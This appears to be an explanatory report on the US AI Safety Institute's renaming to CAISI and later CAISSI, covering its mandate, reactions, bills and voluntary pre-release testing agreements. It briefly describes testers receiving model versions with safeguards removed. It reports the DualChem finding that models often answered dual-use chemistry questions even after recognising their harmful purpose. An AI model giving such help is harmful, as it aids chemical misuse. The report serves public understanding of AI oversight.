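# From AI Safety Institute to CAISI: how the 2025 renaming was received and what continued

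## What the AI Safety Institute was and what Lutnick changed

President Joe Biden's administration created the AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a small US government office for testing advanced AI models, in late 2023. The office belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and methods of measurement. Howard Lutnick, who became Commerce Secretary under President Donald Trump in February 2025, renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and gave it a new list of duties. It took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026.

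Observers disagreed about whether the 2025 change gave the office a new purpose or only a new name. The answer depends largely on whether one looks at its written mandate, its agreements with AI companies, its leadership or its foreign partnerships. The mandate is the easiest to check because Lutnick published it.

### The institute under Biden

The institute dates from a time when governments had several worries about AI. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, mentions fears that AI would perpetuate biases against minorities and that it might threaten civilization. The Biden administration announced the institute at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in late 2023, and the British government set up a counterpart with the same name. The American institute's job was to develop standards and guidelines for safe AI and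 to evaluate the security of new models.

Like NIST, the institute had no power to regulate AI companies, so a developer could disregard its guidance or decline to hand over a model. It relied on companies' cooperation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story by Garance Burke carried by ABC News (2026), describes how leading AI companies under Biden voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new office and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2024 and signed agreements that gave the institute access to their models, though they had no legal duty to do so.

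Companies and other outside organizations could also join the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which was attached to the institute. By early 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help with its guidelines and standards, according to Meyer, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla had not. The consortium kept "Safety" in its name for almost a year after the institute was renamed. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, according to *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards work. The consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its work includes promoting AI technology developed in the United States.

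### January to May 2025

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. That order had called for new safety standards for large AI systems and a report on risks to consumers and the labor market, according to The Verge, as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Trump issued a second order on 23 January 2025. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that this order created a process for undoing what federal agencies had already done in response to Biden's order. Its stated policy was to sustain American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). Lutnick's list of duties that June also used the word "dominance".

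The institute survived this, but its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. Meyer reports no reason. In a LinkedIn post at the time, Kelly praised the staff's technical skill, which she thought no other group in the US government could match, and said she looked forward to their future work on "the science of AI safety". Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had left at the start of the year to head the American National Standards Institute, so neither NIST nor the AI Safety Institute had a permanent head.

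On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were aimed at people on probation, which at US agencies typically lasts for the first year of employment. They would have hit the young institute far harder than an older office, because most of its staff were still on probation. Meyer concluded that the institute was "effectively done for".

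The reports alarmed several advocacy groups. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to notice when AI was likely to create nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cost-cutting at NIST "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that closing the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive. They said little about bias or other social harms and defended the institute mostly on grounds of national security and competition, the same grounds on which Lutnick rebuilt its mandate a few months later.

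Lutnick had given some reason to expect that the office would survive. The Senate confirmed him on 18 February, the day before the layoff reports appeared. At his hearing about three weeks earlier, he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI. He pointed to cybersecurity, where the government had relied on standards with some success, and said that the country should try "a light-touch model like that in AI". He also wanted American standards to lead the world, and an office that writes standards would be useful for that.

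On 29 May 2025, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Musk-led cost-cutting team. Two people familiar with the matter told Axios about the new name. One source had also seen an early draft of the press release, in which the office kept largely the same responsibilities, including international work.

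Five days later the word "Safety" was gone from the name. The evidence that someone toughened the whole plan in those five days is thin. It consists of one person's summary of an early draft, and "largely the same" might also accurately describe the list Lutnick eventually published, since much of that list continues older work.

Lutnick's remarks at the first AI Honors, an awards ceremony, support the same conclusion. He described a place where people could go to ask whether anyone had checked a model, "Is this a safe model?" He said the government was not going to regulate it but would improve "the voluntary models" instead. The institute had broadly done the same since its foundation, checking whether models were safe without regulating them. ETCentric, which takes the quotation from the entertainment news site Deadline, is the only source for the date of the remarks, 27 May.

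### The statement of 3 June 2025

The Commerce Department announced the new name and mandate in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The release describes CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research, and lists six duties.

CAISI's first duty is to work with the rest of NIST on guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Its second duty, the closest to the AI Safety Institute's best-known work, is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may endanger national security. In this work, it is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

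The next two duties concern foreign AI. CAISI is to assess what American and adversary AI systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and the state of international AI competition. It is also to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" that could come from using adversaries' systems, including backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system or steer it.

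CAISI's fifth duty is to coordinate with other parts of the government, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations. Its last duty, the most openly political, is to represent American interests internationally, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

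The office remained inside NIST, as the department stated in the release and NIST (2025) repeated a week later in slides for its advisory committee.

The table below compares these duties with the institute's earlier work as journalists summarized it. Their short summaries are less precise than a founding charter would be. "Added" means only that a duty has no counterpart in those summaries, so the entries marked "kept" are more reliable.

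| Subject | Before June 2025 | Statement of June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | For safe AI, according to Meyer | For the security of AI systems | Narrowed |
| Testing with companies | Joint work on evaluating new models, according to Axios | Voluntary agreements and evaluations | Kept |
| Risks of concern | From bias to threats to civilization, according to Meyer | "Demonstrable" risks to national security | Narrowed |
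| Transparency reports | Guidelines for companies, according to ABC News | No mention | Dropped |
| Adversaries' AI systems | No mention | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors, foreign influence | Added |
| Other federal agencies | No mention | Shared methods and evaluations | Unclear |
| International work | Engagement abroad, according to Axios | Representation of US interests | Kept |
| Foreign regulation | No mention | Opposition to "burdensome" rules | Added |

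Coordination with other agencies is marked "unclear" because an office that tested models for security risks may well have dealt with the security agencies before anyone listed that as one of its tasks. The broad range of risks in the third row is Meyer's account of what worried governments when they founded the American and British institutes, and the American institute may not have worked on all of them.

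The release uses the word "safety" only in the office's old name, and it consistently describes the office's duties in terms of security.

### "Demonstrable risks"

The department did not define "demonstrable". The word most naturally suggests a preference for dangers that a test can show now over dangers expected from future systems or hard to measure. The three examples follow "such as", so the list is open. It omits nuclear risks, which Green-Lowe had raised in February, and the possibility of AI systems escaping human control, but the wording does not forbid work on either. Still, staff who wanted to work on more speculative dangers would have had a harder case to make after June 2025.

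DualChem, a benchmark (a standardized test for AI models) that Scale AI developed with the center and released in October 2026, gives some idea of what a demonstrable risk looks like. It contains 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. One purpose was to measure "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a user, particularly a novice, could do without it. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, the most capable available. They answered correctly about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models often answered a question even after they had identified that it could serve a harmful purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

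Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government chose chemistry, and chemical weapons are one of the three examples in the June statement. Scale and the institute had already announced their partnership in February 2025, the same month as Kelly's departure and the layoff reports. In this case, at least, the 2025 list described work already under way.

### "No longer be limited by these standards"

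Lutnick's own statement in the release was much harsher than the duties listed below it. He said "censorship and regulations" had for far too long served as limits "under the guise of national security". He added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

As a claim about the institute, this is hard to defend. The institute could not issue regulations, and companies took part in its work voluntarily. Musk's companies had stayed out of it. The new mandate also keeps the institute's methods, since CAISI is to develop voluntary standards and sign voluntary agreements. In the next sentence, Lutnick even promises that AI systems will remain secure "to our national security standards".

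By the time the institute was renamed, separate decisions had already removed some binding limits on the industry. Trump revoked Biden's order in January, and the Commerce Department withdrew restrictions on AI chip exports in May, according to ETCentric.

The sentence makes more sense if it is read as a weaker claim. Voluntary guidance can still put pressure on a company, because customers may come to expect it and lawmakers may later copy it into law. Someone who saw the institute as the first step towards regulation could regard a new mandate as a way of preventing that regulation. That would change what companies had reason to expect from the government, but between 2 and 4 June they gained no freedom to do anything the institute could previously have prevented.

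### The second renaming

The CAISI name lasted about sixteen months. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" across the government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies were to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations and then put it to a vote among his social media followers, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

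The order changed very little in law. It defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

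NIST moved quickly. Its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, carries the title NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) and was last edited on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The exact day the center's name changed is less certain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name CAISSI on 12 October, and FedScoop was still calling the center "recently renamed" on 28 October, so the new name most likely took effect in the two weeks after the order. NIST used it on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), an announcement inviting public comment on a draft document.

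The mandate was not rewritten this time. NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six duties as in June 2025, in the same order and almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The list still includes "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples, and opposition to foreign regulation.

The only other difference is a minor one: the page now says "NIST staff" in the two places where the 2025 text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the division that was to work with the center on standards. The page has no date, so that edit may predate the order and be unrelated to it. Further down, under the new name, NIST still lists a "CAISI Assessment" of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

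## How researchers, analysts and lawmakers read the change

The renaming caused less argument than Lutnick's language might have provoked. CIO Dive, a trade publication for corporate technology managers, noted that it drew much less attention than a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress was fighting over at the time. The people who did respond were all working from the same short press release, and they disagreed mainly about whether to judge the office by the duties it listed or by the political language around them.

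### "Core mission under a new name"

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who in February had called cuts at NIST a gift to China, argued most clearly that little had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a press release from Carson's group, quotes him on the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He pointed to the center's list of duties, which covered security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and risks from both American and foreign systems, and took this to mean that the administration saw innovation and security as going together.

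Carson also had a practical reason to stress continuity. He wanted lawmakers to give the center "sufficient resources and authority", and a Republican Congress would more readily fund an office that a Republican administration had endorsed. The press release traces NIST's work on frontier AI to Trump's first term, although the office dates from 2023. This doesn't make Carson wrong about the duties, but his statement omits the parts of Lutnick's text that least fit his reading, including the attack on "censorship and regulations" and the new task of opposing foreign rules.

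Observers who were not asking for funding also saw much continuity. In the week of the announcement, *The moratorium fight continues*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, said the center would do "much of the same work". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue, now in support of a light-touch approach to regulation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has since sponsored several bills on the center, said at a hearing in early 2026 that the office had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk.

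Transformer also cited journalist Garrison Lovely's observation that the statement left out the loss of human control over AI systems. Nextgov reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had described its work in March 2024 as centering on reducing risks from models and on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. Lutnick's list does not mention watermarking.

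The second omission is probably better evidence of change, because Kelly had named watermarking as part of the institute's job, while the institute may or may not have been testing for the danger Lovely raised. Other parts of NIST could still work on watermarking, and in June 2026 a House committee approved a separate bill that would have NIST develop standards for detecting and labeling AI-generated content.

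### Security against safety

Paulo Carvão, a technology policy fellow at Harvard and former IBM executive, first reacted fairly warmly to the renaming but later made the best-developed argument that the office's purpose had changed. On 4 June, the day after the announcement, he wrote that the center kept some of the institute's core objectives and that its emphasis on standards was reassuring. He also noted the contradiction in Lutnick's remarks on standards, and ended by asking whether security would be enough.

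A month later he and two Harvard students answered that it would not. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) describes a pivot from an approach to governing AI that puts long-term risks and public accountability first to one that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. The center's mandate had not changed in that month, so the harsher verdict came from giving more weight to Lutnick's words and the politics around them.

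Their argument depends on a distinction between security and safety. Security work is "well documented and measurable, but potentially narrow", they wrote, because it deals with the technical and operational side of AI systems. They used "safety" to mean a wider commitment to minimize harm, plan for long-term risks and keep new models from causing catastrophes. An office that tests only for security, even if it tests well, could therefore miss much of what its predecessor was meant to find.

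One reply is that NIST is a measurement agency, so it makes sense for it to work on what it can measure. The institute's founding principles partly support this. According to Carvão and colleagues, those principles were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The reply works reasonably well for speculative risks, which are hard to test for.

In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, counted bias and discrimination among AI's best-documented harms, and researchers have spent years measuring them. If she is right, a preference for "demonstrable" risks would not exclude these harms, but a focus on national security would. Oduro also argued that governments now study the harms that threaten the state and neglect many of those that fall on workers, women and minorities.

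Yet Oduro also gave evidence that the narrowing had begun under Biden. At the institute's first public workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". Oduro asked the organizers to have all the groups consider civil society's concerns, since bias could arise in both evaluation and synthetic content. The organizers did not adopt the suggestion, and the proposed group later became "Safety & Security". On this account, the 2025 mandate extended a change already under way, and Carvão and his coauthors drew too sharp a contrast between the two offices.

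Oduro also complained about who would have a say. The old institute had set out to work with universities and civil society as well as companies, whereas Lutnick described the center as industry's point of contact. The office's consortium still had more than 280 member organizations, but Oduro doubted it could achieve much under an administration with so little regard for academics and advocates. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) later praised the center for working with industry, civil society and academia through the same consortium. But SIIA represents companies and is itself a consortium member, so his praise is weak evidence of how the other members fared.

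### OpenAI's "front door"

Carvão and his coauthors also suspected that the new office followed an industry plan. In March 2025, OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a national strategy then in preparation. The company proposed "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a "single, efficient 'front door' to the federal government". The office would coordinate expertise from the agencies that deal with national security and economic competitiveness. Carvão quoted from the proposal in June.

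Less than three months after OpenAI's letter, Lutnick gave the center two roles that closely matched what the company had publicly asked for, as the industry's contact point and as a coordinator among agencies. This does not prove that the letter was the cause, because the institute had already been dealing with AI companies and officials could have reached the same design on their own.

Carvão and colleagues summed up the proposal as "speed over scrutiny", which claims more than their evidence supports. A single contact point can also provide scrutiny if companies bring their models there for testing. OpenAI had supported such testing before. House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists the company, along with Anthropic and Google, among the supporters of a bill to create a permanent federal center for evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and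 safety" of AI systems. Carvão and colleagues also linked the single contact point to a wish to escape state AI laws. Lutnick's statement contains nothing about state laws, and the Senate had just removed the proposed ban on them from its budget bill.

The article analyzes 10,068 public comments. It classifies 41 percent of the submissions from Big Tech companies as "accelerationist", meaning in favor of faster development with fewer restraints. Close to 94 percent of the submissions from civil society focused on the public interest, responsible AI or safety. The article concludes that the renaming ignored civil society.

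But these people were responding to the request about the AI Action Plan, before the new name was announced. Their comments show what organized groups wanted from AI policy in general, not what they thought of the center, which many of them might have welcomed as better than closure. The 94 percent figure also combines several broad themes and covers only civil society groups, so it cannot support the paper's larger claim about what "the public" wanted. The Big Tech submissions classified as accelerationist were a minority, at 41 percent.

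### Industry and the administration's supporters

Trade groups welcomed the change. The Business Software Alliance expected the center to bring "clarity and consistency" to American testing and thought having one main contact in government would encourage "focused collaboration" (BSA, 2025). OpenAI made a similar case for a single point of contact. SIIA (2025) also said it had supported Lutnick's plan. CIO Dive reported that Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council approved of the continued emphasis on voluntary testing and, like Carson, asked for enough resources.

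Some of these groups had backed the office under its old name. Lang's council had endorsed the 2024 House bill, and SIIA had endorsed a Senate bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent. Their support in both periods fits the continuity reading, at least for the features companies cared about, since testing remained voluntary and the office stayed inside NIST. They also did not seem to mind the word "safety". In May 2026, BSA (2026) called the center the right place in government to evaluate models "for safety and national security risks".

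Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came closest to welcoming a narrower office. At the hearing where Obernolte spoke of continuity, Kratsios supported writing the center into law but wanted it to concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. He said good standards would help AI spread through many industries. Obernolte instead emphasized the center's evaluation of models, which he called essential for building "a regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular sectors, according to MeriTalk.

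So the two Republicans agreed that the center should be permanent but wanted rather different kinds of office. Obernolte's plan is also hard to reconcile with Lutnick's promise to free innovators from limits, because the center's tests would help agencies that regulate, even though the center itself would still not regulate anyone.

### What Congress said and did

Few statements by lawmakers address the renaming itself. The most relevant statement came slightly before it, in late May 2025, when the leaders of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Lutnick in support of the institute. According to CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology, they stressed its importance for "understanding, predicting, and preparing for" China's progress in AI.

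CSET noted that Lutnick's announcement endorsed this goal. The timing doesn't establish whether the letter influenced him. But the letter does show that the office's defenders in Congress already associated it with China before June, so the duty to assess adversaries' systems seems less of a break than the formal change suggests.

The executive branch set up the center without legislation, and a later administration could abolish it in the same way. Lawmakers have since proposed several bills that would give it a basis in law and authorize funding. An authorization sets an amount that Congress may later provide through a separate appropriation. The years in the table are fiscal years.

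| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Duties for the center | Funding authorized | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | Voluntary standards, benchmarks, evaluations, documentation standards | No figure in the sponsors' summary | Reintroduced in the Senate after the renaming |
| American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516 | Lieu (D), Obernolte (R) | Measurement, testing and voluntary practices for security and safety | $10 million for 2027 | Introduced in April 2026, referred to seven House committees |
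| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Voluntary security standards, evaluations, monitoring of AI progress | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Draft released in June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Obernolte (R), Foushee (D) | Voluntary testing agreements, security research, assessment of US and foreign systems | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Passed committee in June 2026, not on the House floor by mid-September |

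The Future of AI Innovation Act offers the most direct comparison, because Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young wrote it for the old institute and reintroduced it for the new center. More than 45 organizations urged the Senate Commerce Committee to pass the first version, warning that without such an institute the country "risks ceding leadership" to others, according to the committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Supporters were already defending the institute on grounds of national competition before Trump returned to office.

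The reintroduced bill keeps much of the earlier version, including an outdated label. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* puts the relevant part under the heading "Authorizes the NIST AI Safety Institute" but describes it as establishing CAISI. The center would also develop standards for documenting AI systems transparently, a subject Lutnick's list left out.

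People with quite different concerns endorsed the bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said it "gets the federal role in AI policy exactly right" and praised its fit with the White House's AI Action Plan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, valued its support for "AI safety best practices". Carson also endorsed it. Lekas complained that the British institute had ten times the staff and funding.

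In the House, Obernolte has backed three proposals for the center. The first, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), with Democrat Ted Lieu, keeps "safety" next to security throughout its section on the center. It also reuses the administration's word "demonstrable", but demonstrable safety risks are only one part of the research it would have the center support, which covers risks "across several timescales".

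The second proposal, the Great American AI Act, would make the center part of a larger bargain. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft of nearly 270 pages that would fund the center generously, require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, and stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the ban on such state laws would last three years, and that one safety group objects that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

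In 2025, Carvão and his coauthors had little evidence to connect the center with the campaign against state laws. A year later, this draft linked the two, although it would also require developers to report, which the voluntary testing office could never do. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that lawmakers introduced the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports as a stand-alone bill in July 2026.

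### H.R. 9363

The third proposal has got furthest. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026 with Democrat Valerie Foushee and three other Republicans, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). One of the Republicans, Brian Babin, chairs the House Science Committee, which approved the bill a week later by 29 votes to 0.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that went before the committee, partly follows Lutnick's mandate and partly departs from it. It does not use the word "safety", which the 2024 House bill had used to describe the center's purpose. The center would measure risks to national and economic security, test models under voluntary agreements, and compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries. The director would have no power to regulate, and no government in the United States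 could regulate companies using the information they had handed over. Carson had asked for "authority" in 2025, but the bill would give the center only a legal footing, with no power to compel companies to do anything.

Other provisions would widen the office's work. Lutnick had assigned the center unclassified evaluations, and the bill allows classified ones too. It also adds radiological and nuclear threats to the named risks. An annual report to Congress would have to cover dangerous capabilities that the director expects AI systems "to plausibly possess in the upcoming years". The director could share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries. The bill omits the duty to fight "burdensome" foreign regulation.

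The two parties described the bill in different terms. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office put "safety" in the title of its press release, *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), and mentioned that the center used to be the AI Safety Institute. The committee accepted her amendment on explainability and interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. She withdrew another that would have added child safety assessments. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the bill "critical legislation" and spoke of a bipartisan initiative to measure the risks of advanced AI.

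The main disagreement was about money. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the center for 2026, and the bill would authorize twice that each year. Obernolte called the amount in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in the draft he had released three weeks earlier. He withdrew the amendment after conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. Babin agreed that the funding should rise but wanted to settle the number later.

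*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees had approved that summer had reached a full House vote by 17 September. Trump issued his "Super Intelligence" order twelve days later. H.R. 9363 would name the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name since 2023, and the initials would again be CAISI.

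## Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the office behind them

The voluntary testing agreements that H.R. 9363 would write into law began in August 2024, about ten months before Lutnick renamed the office. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced one memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic, and called them the first agreements of their kind between the US government and industry. Neither was legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). Both agreements continued after the change of president and the renaming, though the center later renegotiated them.

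### How an agreement works

Under the 2024 terms, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. Each would also work with the institute on how to measure models' capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The announcement does not define "major" or set a minimum time for testing. Unless the memoranda are more precise, the companies had considerable freedom to decide what to hand over and when.

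The public version of a model often refuses dangerous requests, which makes it hard for testers to tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or only declines to share it. Developers therefore often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's 5 May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can use these versions to measure what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

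In 2024 the institute planned to use its test results to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Officials elsewhere in the US government may also see the results. By 2026, evaluators from other agencies could take part in the tests and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement includes a commitment to publish a report.

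If a test finds a problem, the company decides what to do about it. NIST wrote of "driving voluntary product improvements", and the center cannot order a change or delay a release. A company that ignored a warning would still know that officials in several agencies had heard it, which probably puts some pressure on the company to act.

The government also has stronger powers outside the agreements. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). A bipartisan group of lawmakers then asked Lutnick what legal authority and technical evaluations the decision was based on, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases.

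It is unclear from the lawmakers' questions whether the center's tests contributed to the controls. If they did, other companies would have a reason to be more careful about what they volunteer, since the findings might be used against them. That could hurt a testing program that depends on cooperation.

### The renegotiated agreements

The release of 5 May 2026 announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Musk's xAI had stayed out of the institute's consortium in 2024, so the office had, if anything, gained standing with the industry since then. NIST added that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not date the renegotiation,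 but the new terms must have come after the White House published the Action Plan in July 2025.

NIST did not list the changed terms either. Its 2024 and 2026 announcements give some idea of the changes, but they are press releases and may leave out a lot. In 2024 the agency wrote about AI safety research "across a range of risk areas". In 2026 it wrote about national security, international competition in AI and testing in classified environments. Both announcements include access before release, assessment after release and joint research.

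The stated purpose therefore narrowed much as the mandate did, which supports the distinction Carvão and his coauthors drew between security and safety. But the center kept early access, which it needs to find problems before the public is exposed to them. The provision for classified testing even goes beyond the unclassified work in Lutnick's mandate.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The total covers assessments made both before and after models were released, and it may go back to 2024. NIST did not name the models or divide the total by company, so we cannot tell from it how many OpenAI or Anthropic models the center tested after June 2025. The total does show that testing continued, because a model that was both state-of-the-art and unreleased in May 2026 had almost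 certainly reached the center after the renaming.

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the three new agreements from its website. On 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to the center's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, the deleted page had explained that government scientists would check the models for weaknesses to cyberattack and for the risk of military misuse. The deletion did not in itself cancel the agreements, but it was odd because they looked like a success for Lutnick's department.

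The center also has agreements with organizations that don't build frontier models. Its arrangement with Scale AI, which produced the DualChem chemistry benchmark, lets the two do joint research. According to NIST, the center has signed a similar agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI systems that the government is buying.

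Fenkell, of Scale, gave FedScoop a practical reason for governments to have their own tests. Models learn from widely circulated tests and then score better on them than they should, so Scale made sure that no model had seen the DualChem questions. This is a good argument for keeping test questions secret, but a weaker one for keeping the results secret.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after NIST announced the new agreements, Trump signed an order that set up a second route for testing models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts three federal bodies in charge: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security. They had 60 days to develop a classified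 process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to design a voluntary framework around it.

The director of the NSA first decides which models are above a threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The order does not name the Commerce Department in this part, though Commerce has a consulting role in the wider framework through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the center anywhere.

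Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, to give operators of critical infrastructure an early chance to strengthen their defenses.

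So the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting.

Developers don't have to take part, and the order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, describes the result as regulation through a secret framework for deciding which models can be released, but the text of the order does not support this. In practice, developers may still feel pressure to take part, especially when the same government has just used export controls against a developer, and outsiders have had little chance to check whether they do.

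In August, a group of senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides to limit access to advanced models, and called for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for details of the government's AI evaluation framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

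Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that secret criteria were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and made honest mistakes more likely. The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

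On paper, the order leaves the center a fair amount of work. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the center remains responsible for biology, chemistry, comparisons with foreign models and developing standards. The order doesn't cancel the center's agreements with developers, and NIST still lists such agreements among the center's duties.

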